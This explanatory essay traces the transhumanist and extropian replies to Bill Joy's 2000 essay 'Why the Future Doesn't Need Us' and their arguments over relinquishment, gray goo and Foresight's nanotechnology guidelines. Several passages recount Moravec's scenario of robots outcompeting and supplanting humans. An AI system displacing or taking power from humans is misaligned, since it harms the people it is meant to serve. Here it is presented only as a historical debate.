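# How Transhumanists Answered Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"

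## Joy's case for relinquishment and the people who answered it

Bill Joy, an American computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the April 2000 issue of the magazine Wired. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could cause human extinction in the 21st century. He proposed that people give up developing the technologies in these fields that are too dangerous, which he called relinquishment. Many of the replies came from transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. They had high hopes for the technologies Joy feared, and some of the writers they admired had described the same dangers before he did.

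### The books behind the essay

Joy developed the Berkeley version of Unix as a graduate student, and at Sun he worked on microprocessors and the Java programming language. He dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of the first reading machine for the blind, in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which he predicted that humans would gain near immortality by merging with robotic technology.

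One passage in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* bothered Joy more than the rest. It described a society so dependent on its machines that switching them off would amount to suicide, and an alternative in which a small elite keeps control and no longer needs anyone else. Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

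Joy drew similar material from Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics programme. In his book *Robot*, Moravec described how North American mammals wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents. He wrote that superior robots in a completely free market would do the same to humans, by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Taxes and laws could delay this, perhaps for a long time, but Joy understood Moravec to mean that robots would eventually succeed us.

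Joy's account of nanotechnology came from Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) described molecular nanotechnology, which means building products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Drexler expected it to bring abundance and cures for almost any disease. He also warned about replicators, machines or organisms that copy themselves. He wrote that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust in days, a scenario that people in the field came to call gray goo. He proposed protecting the biosphere with a kind of immune system made of defensive nanomachines. In the late 1980s he started the Foresight Institute to prepare society for such technologies.

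Joy had known about all this for a decade. He spoke at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference in October 1989 and told the audience that scientists could not ignore the ethics of their work. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, circuits in which single molecules do the work of transistors, had become practical. Joy concluded that computers a million times as powerful as those of 2000 were likely by 2030, and he went back to Drexler's warnings.

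### The argument

Joy's case starts from self-replication. A bomb goes off once, but a robot, engineered organism or nanomachine that can copy itself may become many. Joy knew uncontrolled copying from 25 years of work on computer networks, where at worst it disables a machine or brings down a service. With GNR, his abbreviation for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including artificial intelligence), the copies would cause damage in the physical world.

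Joy's next premise is that individuals and small groups could do the damage, because using GNR would take only knowledge, without rare materials or big facilities. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Building a nuclear weapon, by contrast, took nearly unobtainable materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (Garreau, 2000) reports an interview in which Joy said the problem would be "rogue individuals" and no longer rogue states.

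The harm might also be permanent. Joy compared recalling a released replicator to eradicating every mosquito on Earth. He told the interviewer Casey Walker that a disaster could begin as an accident, or even from a couple of benign things. The knowledge is as hard to recall as the replicators, since people can copy ideas freely without mining or refining anything. There might be little warning, because the step to "wild self-replication" could come as suddenly as the news of a cloned mammal, whereas the last step to the atomic bomb was large and visibly hard.

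Joy also argued that nobody was in a position to slow the development of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). Governments had developed the 20th century's worst weapons in their own laboratories, but competing companies were developing GNR for profit, through small advances that each made sense on its own.

Joy rejected both defence and emigration into space as ways to escape these dangers. He argued that emigration would abandon most of humanity, and that the dangers would probably follow the emigrants. Drexler's shield could develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. Joy gave shields against engineered diseases and robots only two sentences, asserting that the technologies are too powerful to defend against in the time available and that the defences would be at least as dangerous. This is the least developed part of the essay, and the conclusion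 depends heavily on it.

Joy concluded that we should hold back any technology that is too dangerous, and that this meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He called this the only realistic alternative he could see. He did not want to give up all of genetics, since he thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its makers took proper care. But he did not say which kinds of knowledge he would limit, and much of the later dispute was about where he would have drawn the line.

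Joy borrowed two estimates of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". Both are personal judgements. Leslie's estimate also rises if one accepts the doomsday argument, according to which we should hesitate to believe that we are among the very earliest humans who will ever live, and should therefore raise our existing estimate of the risk of extinction. Joy added that neither estimate included horrible outcomes short of extinction.

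### Precedents and means of enforcement

Joy's cautionary precedent is the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos began work because they feared Hitler would get one first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this mostly to momentum, since the first test was so close. They went ahead with that test although an early calculation had suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. After the war, Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the project, helped draft a plan for nations to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the version that the United States proposed in June 1946, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

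Joy's hopeful precedent is biological weapons. The United States gave up developing them unilaterally and without preconditions because they were very hard to create but easy to copy, so an American programme would have ended up arming others. Treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 followed. But the abandoned programme was military, and Joy conceded that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses. He also conceded that verification gets harder the more closely forbidden work resembles permitted work.

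He therefore called for inspections of both physical sites and cyberspace, modeled on the biological weapons regime but on an unprecedented scale. Companies would have to open up their work and would get new forms of intellectual property protection in return. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom, but thought the loss was justified.

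### Two fears

Joy's essay raises two fears that call for different answers. One is that people will be killed, by gray goo, by robots that outcompete them, or by what Joy called a White Plague, after Frank Herbert's novel about a molecular biologist who builds a selective disease out of revenge. The other is that people will survive as something no longer human. Joy thought that if we downloaded our minds into machines, the result would probably not be like a human life in any sense we understand, and "our humanity may well be lost". Genetic engineering might also split us into separate and unequal species, undermining the equality on which democracy rests. Joy had already raised the fear of losing our humanity in a short talk of October 1999, printed the next year as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*. He said that the new technologies force us to ask "what we are to become",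 and that science cannot answer the question.

A transhumanist could fully share Joy's first fear, but the second was of an outcome many transhumanists hoped for. When Joy raised the second fear with his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. Joy's policy would guard against both outcomes because the same research leads to both. People who feared only the first therefore had a reason to look for a narrower policy.

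The best organised were the extropians, followers of the philosopher Max More, who ran the Extropy Institute and its busy mailing list. The Institute's stated aims were to use technology to extend healthy life, raise intelligence, and improve psychology and social systems. One extropian whom Jim McClellan profiled in *Up, up and away* (1995) was already choosing the body he would like once he had uploaded his mind to a computer. The extropians also discussed the dangers, and Mike Linksvayer, a member of the list, wrote in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000) that he had read nothing there to suggest that human extinction was not a real possibility. In the same message he explained Joy's "extinction" as "presumably with no posthuman successor".

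### March to July 2000

Newspapers covered the essay before most readers had the magazine. In Garreau's article, published in the Washington Post on 12 March, Joy likened his warning to Albert Einstein's letter alerting President Roosevelt to the atomic bomb. When asked how he would stop the danger, Joy stumbled and ended with "I'm trailing off here." The next day John Markoff (2000) reported that Joy did not expect that anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world, a doubt that fits awkwardly with the essay's proposal. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's technology chief, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, and that he thought change frightened them.

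On 1 April the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a public symposium at Stanford University, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" According to the announcement forwarded by Doug Engelbart (2000), the main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. The panelists were the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, Kevin Kelly of Wired, the astronomer Frank Drake and John Koza, the inventor of genetic programming. Christine Peterson, the executive director of Foresight, asked its friends to help keep the tone friendly.

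The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a report by an attendee who liked Joy, says that between 700 and 800 people came. Linksvayer, who did not like Joy, heard two separate debates. In one, about how soon machines would match human intelligence, Holland and Koza doubted Kurzweil's and Moravec's timetables. In the other, about relinquishment, Koza gave Joy some support, while Merkle and Moravec opposed Joy with support from Kurzweil.

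In Linksvayer's summary, the main argument of Joy's talk was that people would soon be able to make extremely virulent pathogens in a basement, and that a few of the world's millions of disturbed people would be enough to doom everyone. Linksvayer remembered him putting the chance of extinction at 30 to 50 percent, which looks like a combination of Leslie's figure and Kurzweil's. Joy offered few details of relinquishment beyond arms control, though he once mentioned strict corporate liability as a deterrent. In a note to the essay, he had cited David Forrest's analysis that strict liability would, in theory, rule out developing nanotechnology altogether, because no company could cover the cost of a destroyed biosphere.

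In his talk at the symposium (2000), Moravec replied to Joy that knowledge of how to make dynamite had spread everywhere too, and that societies had evolved defences against its misuse much as organisms evolved immune systems. An engineered disease might do considerable damage, he said, but then a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had made it. He also put the possibility of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero" because, as Joy himself had argued, they need no special materials and work on a small scale. His argument about enforcing relinquishment is strong, but his argument about defence assumes that enough people would survive the first attack to organise a response, which is least certain with a fast replicator.

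Merkle proposed what he called the broadcast architecture, in which nanomachines would receive their instructions from outside instead of carrying a full set, as a cell does in its DNA. This should make a runaway replicator much less likely. Linksvayer objected that storing instructions in a nanomachine looked easy, and that a machine that accepts broadcast instructions can accept bad ones. He also complained that Merkle wisecracked instead of addressing Joy's points, and The Integrity Papers' reporter had a similar impression. When Joy asked whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive, Merkle gave an evasive answer. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development, and the audience laughed. According to the same reporter, Kurzweil conceded half an hour later that going full speed ahead on everything was probably naive.

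More had talked with Hofstadter the day before the event. The day after it, More announced in a message to the list (2000) that the Extropy Institute would collect comments on a web page. In a later message, Gina Miller (2000) quoted an extropian who marvelled that the group's ideas had "gone mainstream in just 10 years". On 18 May the Institute announced More's own essay in reply in a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000). According to the release, Joy "says 'no'" to genetic engineering, molecular nanotechnology, robotics and artificial intelligence, which is a broader refusal than the one in Joy's essay. In June, Foresight published guidelines for developing nanotechnology safely.

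Wired's July issue printed about ten pages of responses from 85 readers. A list member described them in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000). He had expected them to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here", and was disappointed that most were favourable. Wired's editors chose which letters to print, so they are a poor measure of wider opinion, but a disappointed opponent had no motive to exaggerate Joy's support. Many correspondents shared Joy's forebodings, and others mainly welcomed the discussion. The novelist Bruce Sterling approved of a technologist speaking publicly about a moral crisis. Kurzweil, whose longer reply *Promise and Peril* (2000) came out in October, wrote that he and Joy differed only over the "granularity" of relinquishment. Vernor Vinge, another novelist, liked the word and cautioned that a ban is probably a bad one if enforcing it requires what it forbids.

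In *Re: Responses to Joy in Wired*, posted to the list that same day, Hal Finney (2000) regretted that Joy had lumped the three technologies together. Finney thought most nanomachines would not replicate, because the ability would make them bulky and slow, so the main worry with nanotechnology was misuse. He worried more about accidents with biotechnology, because it replicates by nature. He saw a subtler difficulty with artificial intelligence, that of living in a world where humans may not be the most intelligent beings.

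## The objections to giving up whole technologies

The extropians began arguing about Joy's essay before most of them had read it. In *The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), posted on 13 March, M. E. Smith, who followed the extropians' list through its online archive, recommended the essay as thoughtful and well informed, though "quite anti-extropian". Smith expected an overwhelming majority of humanity to side with Joy. That night, in *Luddites are everywhere!* (2000), John Clark called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and thought it a little sad to find such an attitude in the heart of Silicon Valley. Much of the list's criticism came in replies to these two messages.

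More had not read the essay when the threads began. In his reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published on 7 May 2000, he argued that relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling". He also accused Joy of ignoring earlier thinking on the subject, which is unfair because Joy's essay quotes Drexler and Moravec and discusses Kurzweil's book.

More and the list raised four main objections: Joy had too narrow an idea of survival, he considered the stakes but not the odds, he left out what would be lost by stopping, and nobody could make the whole world stop. Most of the critics thought he wanted whole fields closed down. Later in 2000, according to a Foresight Institute news item, Joy said he was simply calling for a return to common sense, and that people who heard a call for a research ban had misinterpreted him. But he had asked for limits on "certain kinds of knowledge"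 without naming them, so he was partly responsible for the misreading.

### What counts as survival

A list member replied to Smith that "the end of humanity" can mean either the end of "humanity as we know it", people who are biologically and mentally like the humans of the past, or the end of any intelligence that resembles us. Extropians, the member wrote, would not support a world that turned into gray goo or lost all human life to a biotechnology mistake, but they accepted that humanity might change a great deal within a century and perhaps stop being biological. Moravec went further and did not mind if robots replaced us entirely, since they would be our "mind children". The member had some sympathy with this view, arguing that most people would not fight their children to keep them from taking over the Earth, and that fighting our mind children sounded like "mindless genetic programming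 talking".

Finney made the same case in January 2001. He did not think it mattered much whether our descendants are "meat or metal", and asked why we should be horrified to die and leave machines behind when we already expect to die and leave children behind.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, called Joy's essay a sermon, not an academic argument. He thought its key intuition was that people who download themselves into machines would lose their humanity, and that the same intuition drives most fears of the future. He compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who disinherits a grandson for turning out too different, forgetting that his own ancestors from ten thousand generations ago might have disapproved of him. Hanson saw no reason for horror if Joy's descendants chose to become more robotic one step at a time.

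These arguments assume that machines descended from us could carry on what we value, and that we would get there by gradual, voluntary steps. Joy doubted both. He wrote in his essay that the robots "would in no sense be our children". He gave a better reason in the interview with Walker: if we create silicon life and let it evolve, "it won't be human for long". Hanson's grandfather knows that his grandchildren will be human, but machines left to evolve might keep nothing we would recognise. Joy did not object to people living much longer in human bodies as we know them.

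Jim Fehlinger, in his answer to Finney, noticed another weakness in the comparison with children. Moravec had suggested that unenhanced humans might need protection, and might require anyone who wanted to expand beyond a certain limit to resign from the human race and leave for space. Parents do not usually need such protection from their children. Our children outlive us, but the robots in Moravec's free market would price us out of food and energy while we were still alive. Hanson's "voluntarily" covers only the people who choose to change, not those who would rather stay as they are and must then compete with them.

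Max More thought humans could avoid this conflict by absorbing the machines. He preferred Kurzweil's future, in which we gradually augment ourselves until the machines "become part of us", to what he called Moravec's apartheid of human and machine. He complained that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's version, but Joy had called it the second dream of robotics and raised it with Danny Hillis. The artist Natasha Vita-More, in *Imagination Redux* (2000), dismissed Joy's question about whether we would still be ourselves as "single-track and isolated thinking", which does not answer the question.

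The objection about survival applies to only part of Joy's essay. An engineered plague or gray goo would leave no successors, and the list member who drew the distinction had said from the start that extropians opposed both.

### Odds as well as stakes

On 14 March the list received a long critique of the essay, which Hanson attributed to Finney in his reply. Finney recalled that Tim May used to sign his Usenet posts "Y2K: It's not the odds, it's the stakes." Y2K was the fear that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Very little happened. Finney admitted that the scare had fooled him. He concluded that the odds of a catastrophe had been close to zero and that odds are "pretty important too". He thought Joy was making a similar mistake.

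Finney also argued that the dangers were smaller than Joy thought. He answered the threat of Moravec's robots with comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising in what they are least bad at and trading. The list had debated gray goo at length and concluded that it was not easy to devise a kind that comparable technology could not defeat. He added that nuclear weapons had not ended the world, though many people had predicted they would. After the Stanford symposium, he argued that the genetic threat in GNR was the old threat of biological weapons under a new name, and that existing weapons of mass destruction were arguably more dangerous.

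Some of these arguments are weaker than they look. Comparative advantage implies that humans could gain from trade with robots, but not that humans would earn enough to eat once robots were bidding for the same land and energy. We can learn little about plagues from Y2K. Programmers also spent years repairing software before the date, so the New Year may have been quiet partly because people heeded the warning.

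More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that we should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward, while disbelief risks eternal damnation. More granted that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it drastically cut the risk of extinction with little sacrifice, but he complained that Joy, like Pascal, "loads the dice".

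Neither comparison rebuts an argument from a risk that is small but not negligible. Pascal's Wager is suspicious because an infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice, however unlikely the reward. Joy's loss was finite and the probabilities he quoted were large. Relinquishment is worthwhile if the amount by which it lowers the probability of extinction, multiplied by the loss from extinction, is greater than the harm it does. Counting only the six billion people alive in 2000, lowering that probability by one percentage point would save 60 million lives on average. A critic therefore has to show that relinquishment would barely reduce the risk or would do enormous harm. More did not estimate the risk of extinction. He argued that relinquishment would not reduce it and would do great harm, so his point about odds depends on his points about feasibility and harm.

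Two members of the list put numbers on the danger. Zero Powers, who claimed to be as keen on far-out technology as anybody there, treated Kurzweil's "better than even" chance of survival as 50 percent and rejected the gamble: "Heads you get immortality and unlimited wealth. Tails you get global sterilization." Powers had little confidence in Drexler's shields and wanted a lot more debate before taking that risk.

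Robert Bradbury replied that Kurzweil was a pessimist and put our chances of survival at "more like 80-90%". He thought engineers were steadily getting better at building systems that do little harm when they fail, and would be able to simulate new designs before releasing them. He also thought terrorists would struggle to find recruits once technology had met everyone's needs. He worried more about asteroids than about biotechnology or nanotechnology, and most of all about self-evolving AIs with no moral code. Bradbury evidently meant his figure to be reassuring, but it leaves a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, or an average of 600 million to 1.2 billion deaths by the same arithmetic. He differed from Powers mostly in believing that waiting was dangerous too.

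Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, thought the evidence was too weak to act on. In a reply to Joy that the Foresight Institute excerpted, he wrote that we should wait to find out whether anything beyond our imagination supports the dangers. Waiting is sensible if the evidence will arrive before the disaster, but Joy had argued that it might not, because the step to uncontrolled replication could come suddenly.

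### The cost of stopping

Bradbury told Powers, "There *is* a cost to slowing down." He thought hunger alone killed as many people as a full 747 crashing into a mountain every hour. With 400 people on each plane, that would be about 3.5 million deaths a year.

Finney complained that Joy said nothing about the poor people who would suffer and die if his policy held back economic growth, or about the dangers of universal monitoring. He suggested that Joy, who was probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars, give away his wealth and try subsistence farming before lecturing anyone on stopping growth. Later that day he wrote that Kaczynski's victims "pale in comparison to the excess deaths" that would follow from Joy's prescription. Joy had invited some of this by calling for alternatives to "the culture of perpetual economic growth". But deaths on that scale would follow only if Joy wanted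 to stop most technology, and his support for golden rice suggests he didn't.

More developed the objection furthest. He wrote that billions of people were ill or hungry, and that the technologies Joy wanted to give up offered solutions. Implants were already restoring hearing and sight. More said he too worried about the extinction of human beings, but saw it happening every day, one person at a time: "We call this serial extinction of humanity 'aging and death'." He predicted that people would look back with horror on crowds who protested against genetically modified crops but never demonstrated for research into ageing. The Extropy Institute's press release of 18 May repeated his charge that holding back would mean "unforgivable lassitude and complicity in the face of entropy and death".

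More's argument assumes that the technologies would produce the cures, that relinquishment would block them, and that we are responsible for deaths we could have prevented. Joy largely agreed about the cures. In his essay, he expected genetic engineering to bring treatments for most diseases and thought the three technologies together could significantly lengthen our lives.

Joy faced the hardest version of the objection in February 2001, at a forum in Grace Cathedral in San Francisco. *Guiding Science* (Scheinin, 2001), a San Jose Mercury News article that a member reposted to the list, describes a discussion there of whether to pursue gene therapies that might save a child from incurable cancer. "No, we don't have to fix it," Joy said, if the consequences for society are dire. He added that people had left the room when he said he "could imagine letting someone suffer to protect the group".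 Ken Culver, who directed pharmacogenetics at the drug company Novartis, answered that the issue was not individual health but "all our health". Joy replied that not knowing everything "may have group benefit as well".

Culver was right that Joy's example understated the harm of giving up a technology, since withholding a cure from one child means withholding it from everyone with the disease. But More's phrase "serial extinction" blurs the difference between individual deaths and extinction. When people die one at a time, others are born who can still find the cures, but after an extinction nobody can. Somewhat over 50 million people died in 2000, less than one percent of those alive. Even if the new technologies would have ended death altogether, a year's delay that lowered the risk of extinction by about one percentage point would have been worth it, without counting future generations.

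This calculation supports Joy only if the delay is short or makes people much safer, and he set no time limit. A society that permanently gives up a technology also gives up its cures, and everyone who might have used them goes without. More's objection is strongest here, because Joy never tried to weigh that loss against the risk.

More then admitted that the calculation would not settle the matter for him. Even if relinquishment improved our odds of survival, he wrote, it would not be the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge and intellectual, emotional and spiritual progress. He found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". Joy had quoted Friedrich Nietzsche on the dangers of seeking truth at any price. More replied that Nietzsche liked those dangers, and quoted his Zarathustra, who asks how man shall be overcome while the most cautious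 people ask how man may be preserved.

More may well be the better reader of Nietzsche, but his admission leaves him open to an objection. People may risk their own lives for knowledge, but the risk Joy described would fall on everyone, including those who would much rather be safe. More had mocked Joy for imagining that six billion people would agree to relinquishment, but they had not agreed to take the risk either. Knowledge and progress would also end if everyone died, so anyone who prefers the search for knowledge to safety still needs to know how likely the search is to end in disaster.

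### Whether anyone could make the world stop

Joy had written that our future would be much less dangerous "if we could agree, as a species" on what we wanted. More called this a utopian fantasy. He argued that people would not give up technologies that promised them enormous benefits and military power, and that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. If only some countries held back, they would disarm the responsible and leave the technology to the hateful and authoritarian. "Unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament", More wrote, and he hoped that Joy would never become a successful Neville Chamberlain. He wanted open societies to speed up instead and to concentrate on defences.

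Others on the list thought that the knowledge would spread whatever anyone decided. Ken Clements, who admired the essay and expected it to be a watershed, argued that the most important information in any technical race is that the thing can be done. Biology had already shown that replicators can exist, so he thought people would inevitably extend that knowledge. In the reply that Foresight excerpted, Dertouzos objected that Joy wanted us to judge technologies in advance, when we cannot agree even with hindsight whether cars have been good or bad for society.

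The nuclear precedent supports More's case less than he supposed. Over 50 years after Hiroshima, fewer than ten states had nuclear weapons, so controls had at least slowed their spread. But the controls worked largely because the materials are hard to obtain, and Joy's premise was that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics need no rare materials. If he was right, the nuclear precedent gives less reason to expect that controls on these technologies would work.

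Joy's favourite precedent, the American decision to give up biological weapons, also came under attack. In *Wait a Nano-Second*, an article forwarded to the list in July, Glenn Reynolds and Dave Kopel (2000) pointed out that both superpowers had given these weapons a low priority before the 1972 treaty, but that the Soviet Union drastically increased its effort afterwards. It set up the Biopreparat organisation and accumulated huge stocks of smallpox bred to be more lethal. Once the Americans were likely to stop, the Soviets could hope for a decisive advantage. Reynolds and Kopel expected a ban on nanotechnology to give outlaws the same incentive.

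The Soviet programme is not a fair test of Joy's proposal, because he wanted inspections and the 1972 treaty had no inspection system. But it does show how much he was asking of inspectors, who would have to find small groups with ordinary equipment as well as large state programmes. According to the Foresight Institute's report of a debate at Carnegie Mellon University, Kurzweil said that preventing what Joy feared would basically mean stopping all technological development, and would probably require militaristic state control.

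Joy has a better reply to the charge of unilateral disarmament in the example of biological weapons, which he says the United States gave up to avoid arming others. A country can therefore become safer by holding back alone if the research would help attackers more than defenders. Reynolds and Kopel themselves noted that nobody had used the weapons, and thought political and cultural restraint was the best explanation.

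The disagreement about unilateral restraint thus depends on whether further research favours defence. More assumed that it does. Joy told Walker that it does not, because a defence against engineered viruses has to stop every one, including new ones. Neither offered much evidence. At the San Francisco forum, Scheinin reported, Joy cited Russian scientists who had made a vaccine-resistant anthrax in 1990 and Australians who had accidentally created a disease that killed their laboratory mice. Both cases support his view of the danger, but the Russian one also counts against his remedy, since the Soviet Union had signed the treaty. By then Joy was also suggesting limits on free speech to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading.

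Two critics pointed to Joy's own work. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at the same forum, told Joy that if he shut Sun she would close her laboratory, because robotics depended on the fast computers he had helped to create. Finney, in *Relinquish JXTA* (2001), noticed that Joy's new system for linking computers directly to one another had no features that would let society restrict its use. He called Joy a hypocrite but conceded that nobody would want to work on a project that others could easily switch off. This concession is more useful than the insult because general-purpose tools help forbidden research along with everything else, and a company that builds restrictions into its tools will probably lose customers to one that does not.

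Several people on the list accepted this objection but still thought Joy was right about the danger. Spike Jones left the Stanford symposium unconvinced, but believed that Joy had strong arguments that people needed to address. Jones had learned at his own company that philosophical arguments "go out the window when there is money to be made", which supports Joy's account of commercial pressure but makes his remedy look hopeless. D. den Otter thought that stopping progress was neither possible nor desirable, since we would still die of natural causes, and that advanced technology would probably kill us all sooner or later. He thought the only way out was to go into space, and did not expect even that to help against AI.

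In February 2001 another member suggested that Joy must have lost his mind to write of "the further perfection of extreme evil". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered that Joy was "perfectly right", because evil advances as technology does. Yudkowsky considered all the threats in the essay "more or less real" and called only the remedies unworkable.

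## Giving up only the most dangerous designs

Kurzweil also took the threats seriously, but he thought giving up less than Joy proposed could work. In *Promise and Peril*, he wrote that he often ended up defending Joy in public debates against people who called self-replicating technologies infeasible. He expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and that self-replicating nanomachines would follow, probably after more than two decades.

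### Kurzweil's three levels

Kurzweil distinguished three levels of relinquishment and accepted only the narrowest. People could renounce all technology, as Kaczynski wanted, or abandon whole fields, such as nanotechnology. The narrowest level, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, meant giving up particular designs and capabilities while continuing with the rest of the field.

He thought renouncing all technology was neither desirable nor feasible, and doubted that many people in 2000 would want to go back to the short, disease-filled lives of two centuries earlier. He also thought nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it comes from a trend towards miniaturisation in all technology, and many groups pursue it for different reasons. Competition would keep them going, since stopping would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations".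 A ban would also drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

More claimed that the world would never agree to stop, and the economic argument adds a motive for refusing. It explains why no company or country would want to stop alone, but not why stopping together would be a mistake. The argument about underground work assumes that hidden groups could make progress without an open industry to supply them with parts and ideas. Joy could not easily dispute that assumption, because his own case depended on what small groups could do.

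Kurzweil again quoted Kaczynski, who had written that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, since medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computer science. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled. This supports his case against abandoning whole fields, but it is a problem for fine-grained relinquishment, which can remove the bad parts only where dangerous designs can be separated from useful ones.

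Kurzweil's two examples of dangerous designs that could be given up separately come from nanotechnology. Engineers would give up machines that can replicate in a natural environment, and would use Merkle's broadcast architecture instead of machines that carry their own instructions for replication. Kurzweil admitted that this architecture is impossible in biology as it exists, though he thought nanotechnology might eventually replace the DNA in cells with codes supplied from outside. His best safeguard would therefore come too late for engineered pathogens, the danger he expected first.

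Besides fine-grained relinquishment, he wanted regulators, defences designed for each technology, and computer-assisted police surveillance, which he knew would conflict with privacy. In his letter to Wired, quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he wrote that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself but would give us more time to develop defences.

Vinge doubted bans that need "nonrelinquished enforcement." If everyone else gives up nanomachines but the police need them to catch cheats, the police have a monopoly on the forbidden technology and have to keep improving it to stay ahead. A ban on only the most dangerous designs may avoid this problem, since inspectors could use nanomachines that cannot replicate to hunt for wild replicators. The problem would be harder to avoid with artificial intelligence if only equally intelligent machines could catch the violators.

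### The comparison with computer viruses

Kurzweil cited computer viruses, self-replicating entities that had not existed a few decades earlier, as evidence that defences can keep up. An "immune system" of defences developed in response to them, despite fears that they would become sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infect. He estimated the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit we get from computers and the links between them.

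He anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and argued that this strengthens his case. Because viruses are usually harmless to human life, more people are willing to write them, and we respond to them fairly calmly. He expected a far more intense response to replicators that could kill on a large scale.

Both effects are plausible, but the comparison with computer viruses still doesn't hold if a single failure could be irreversible. Suppose a defence stops 99.9 percent of attacks. That would be an excellent record against computer viruses, because people can repair the damage from the rest. But if any successful attack kills everyone, a thousand independent attempts would give a 63 percent chance of extinction. Kurzweil could answer that deadlier replicators would attract fewer attackers and prompt better defences. With only ten attempts and a defence that stops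 99.99 percent of them, the risk falls to about 0.1 percent.

But such a defence has to work the first time. Programmers learned to stop computer viruses largely by studying ones that had already infected somebody, and the networks survived those infections. Joy was also worried about the worst case, and we can learn little about that from Kurzweil's point about average damage.

### Foresight's guidelines

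The most detailed attempt to specify which designs to give up began before Joy's essay. On 19–21 February 1999, the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop in Monterey, California, on rules for research in molecular nanotechnology. Drexler, Merkle, Peterson and Reynolds took part. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, later reviewed the draft rules critically, and Merkle and Neil Jacobstein revised them.

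Joy contributed to the guidelines too. According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, the organisers invited him to a session on draft 3.6 in May 2000, where he made several constructive suggestions. Foresight's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* also lists him among the guests, along with Drexler, Merkle and Jacobstein. Jacobstein used comments from the session and later discussions in draft 3.7, which Foresight published in June.

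The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". A factory could still use replicators under controlled conditions. The drafters recommended several safeguards to keep an escaped machine from multiplying:

- A machine could depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would run out of something essential outside the factory.
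- It could depend on broadcast instructions in order to replicate, and in some cases to operate at all.
- If it carried a blueprint of itself, encryption could make any copying error scramble the whole blueprint. An ordinary mutation may leave a working machine with one altered part, which could then evolve. A scrambled blueprint would build nothing.
- It could have a termination date, after which it would stop working.

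The thought of gray goo once depressed the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel for months, but he came to find such accidents unlikely. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) wrote that nobody had built John von Neumann's self-replicating machine in the half century since von Neumann described it, and that a replicator able to "go wild" would be harder still to build. He thought that anyone who could build one could also design it to make mutations impossible.

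These safeguards protect well against accidents, but someone who wants to build gray goo will leave them out. The drafters partly accepted this. They meant to cover most of the risks of normal development and use, and to reduce the risk of deliberate abuse "as much as possible". It was also hard to write exact rules for machines that nobody knew how to build. John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and a co-author pointed out in an essay excerpted by the Foresight Institute that no one had laid out a detailed route from simulations to practical systems.

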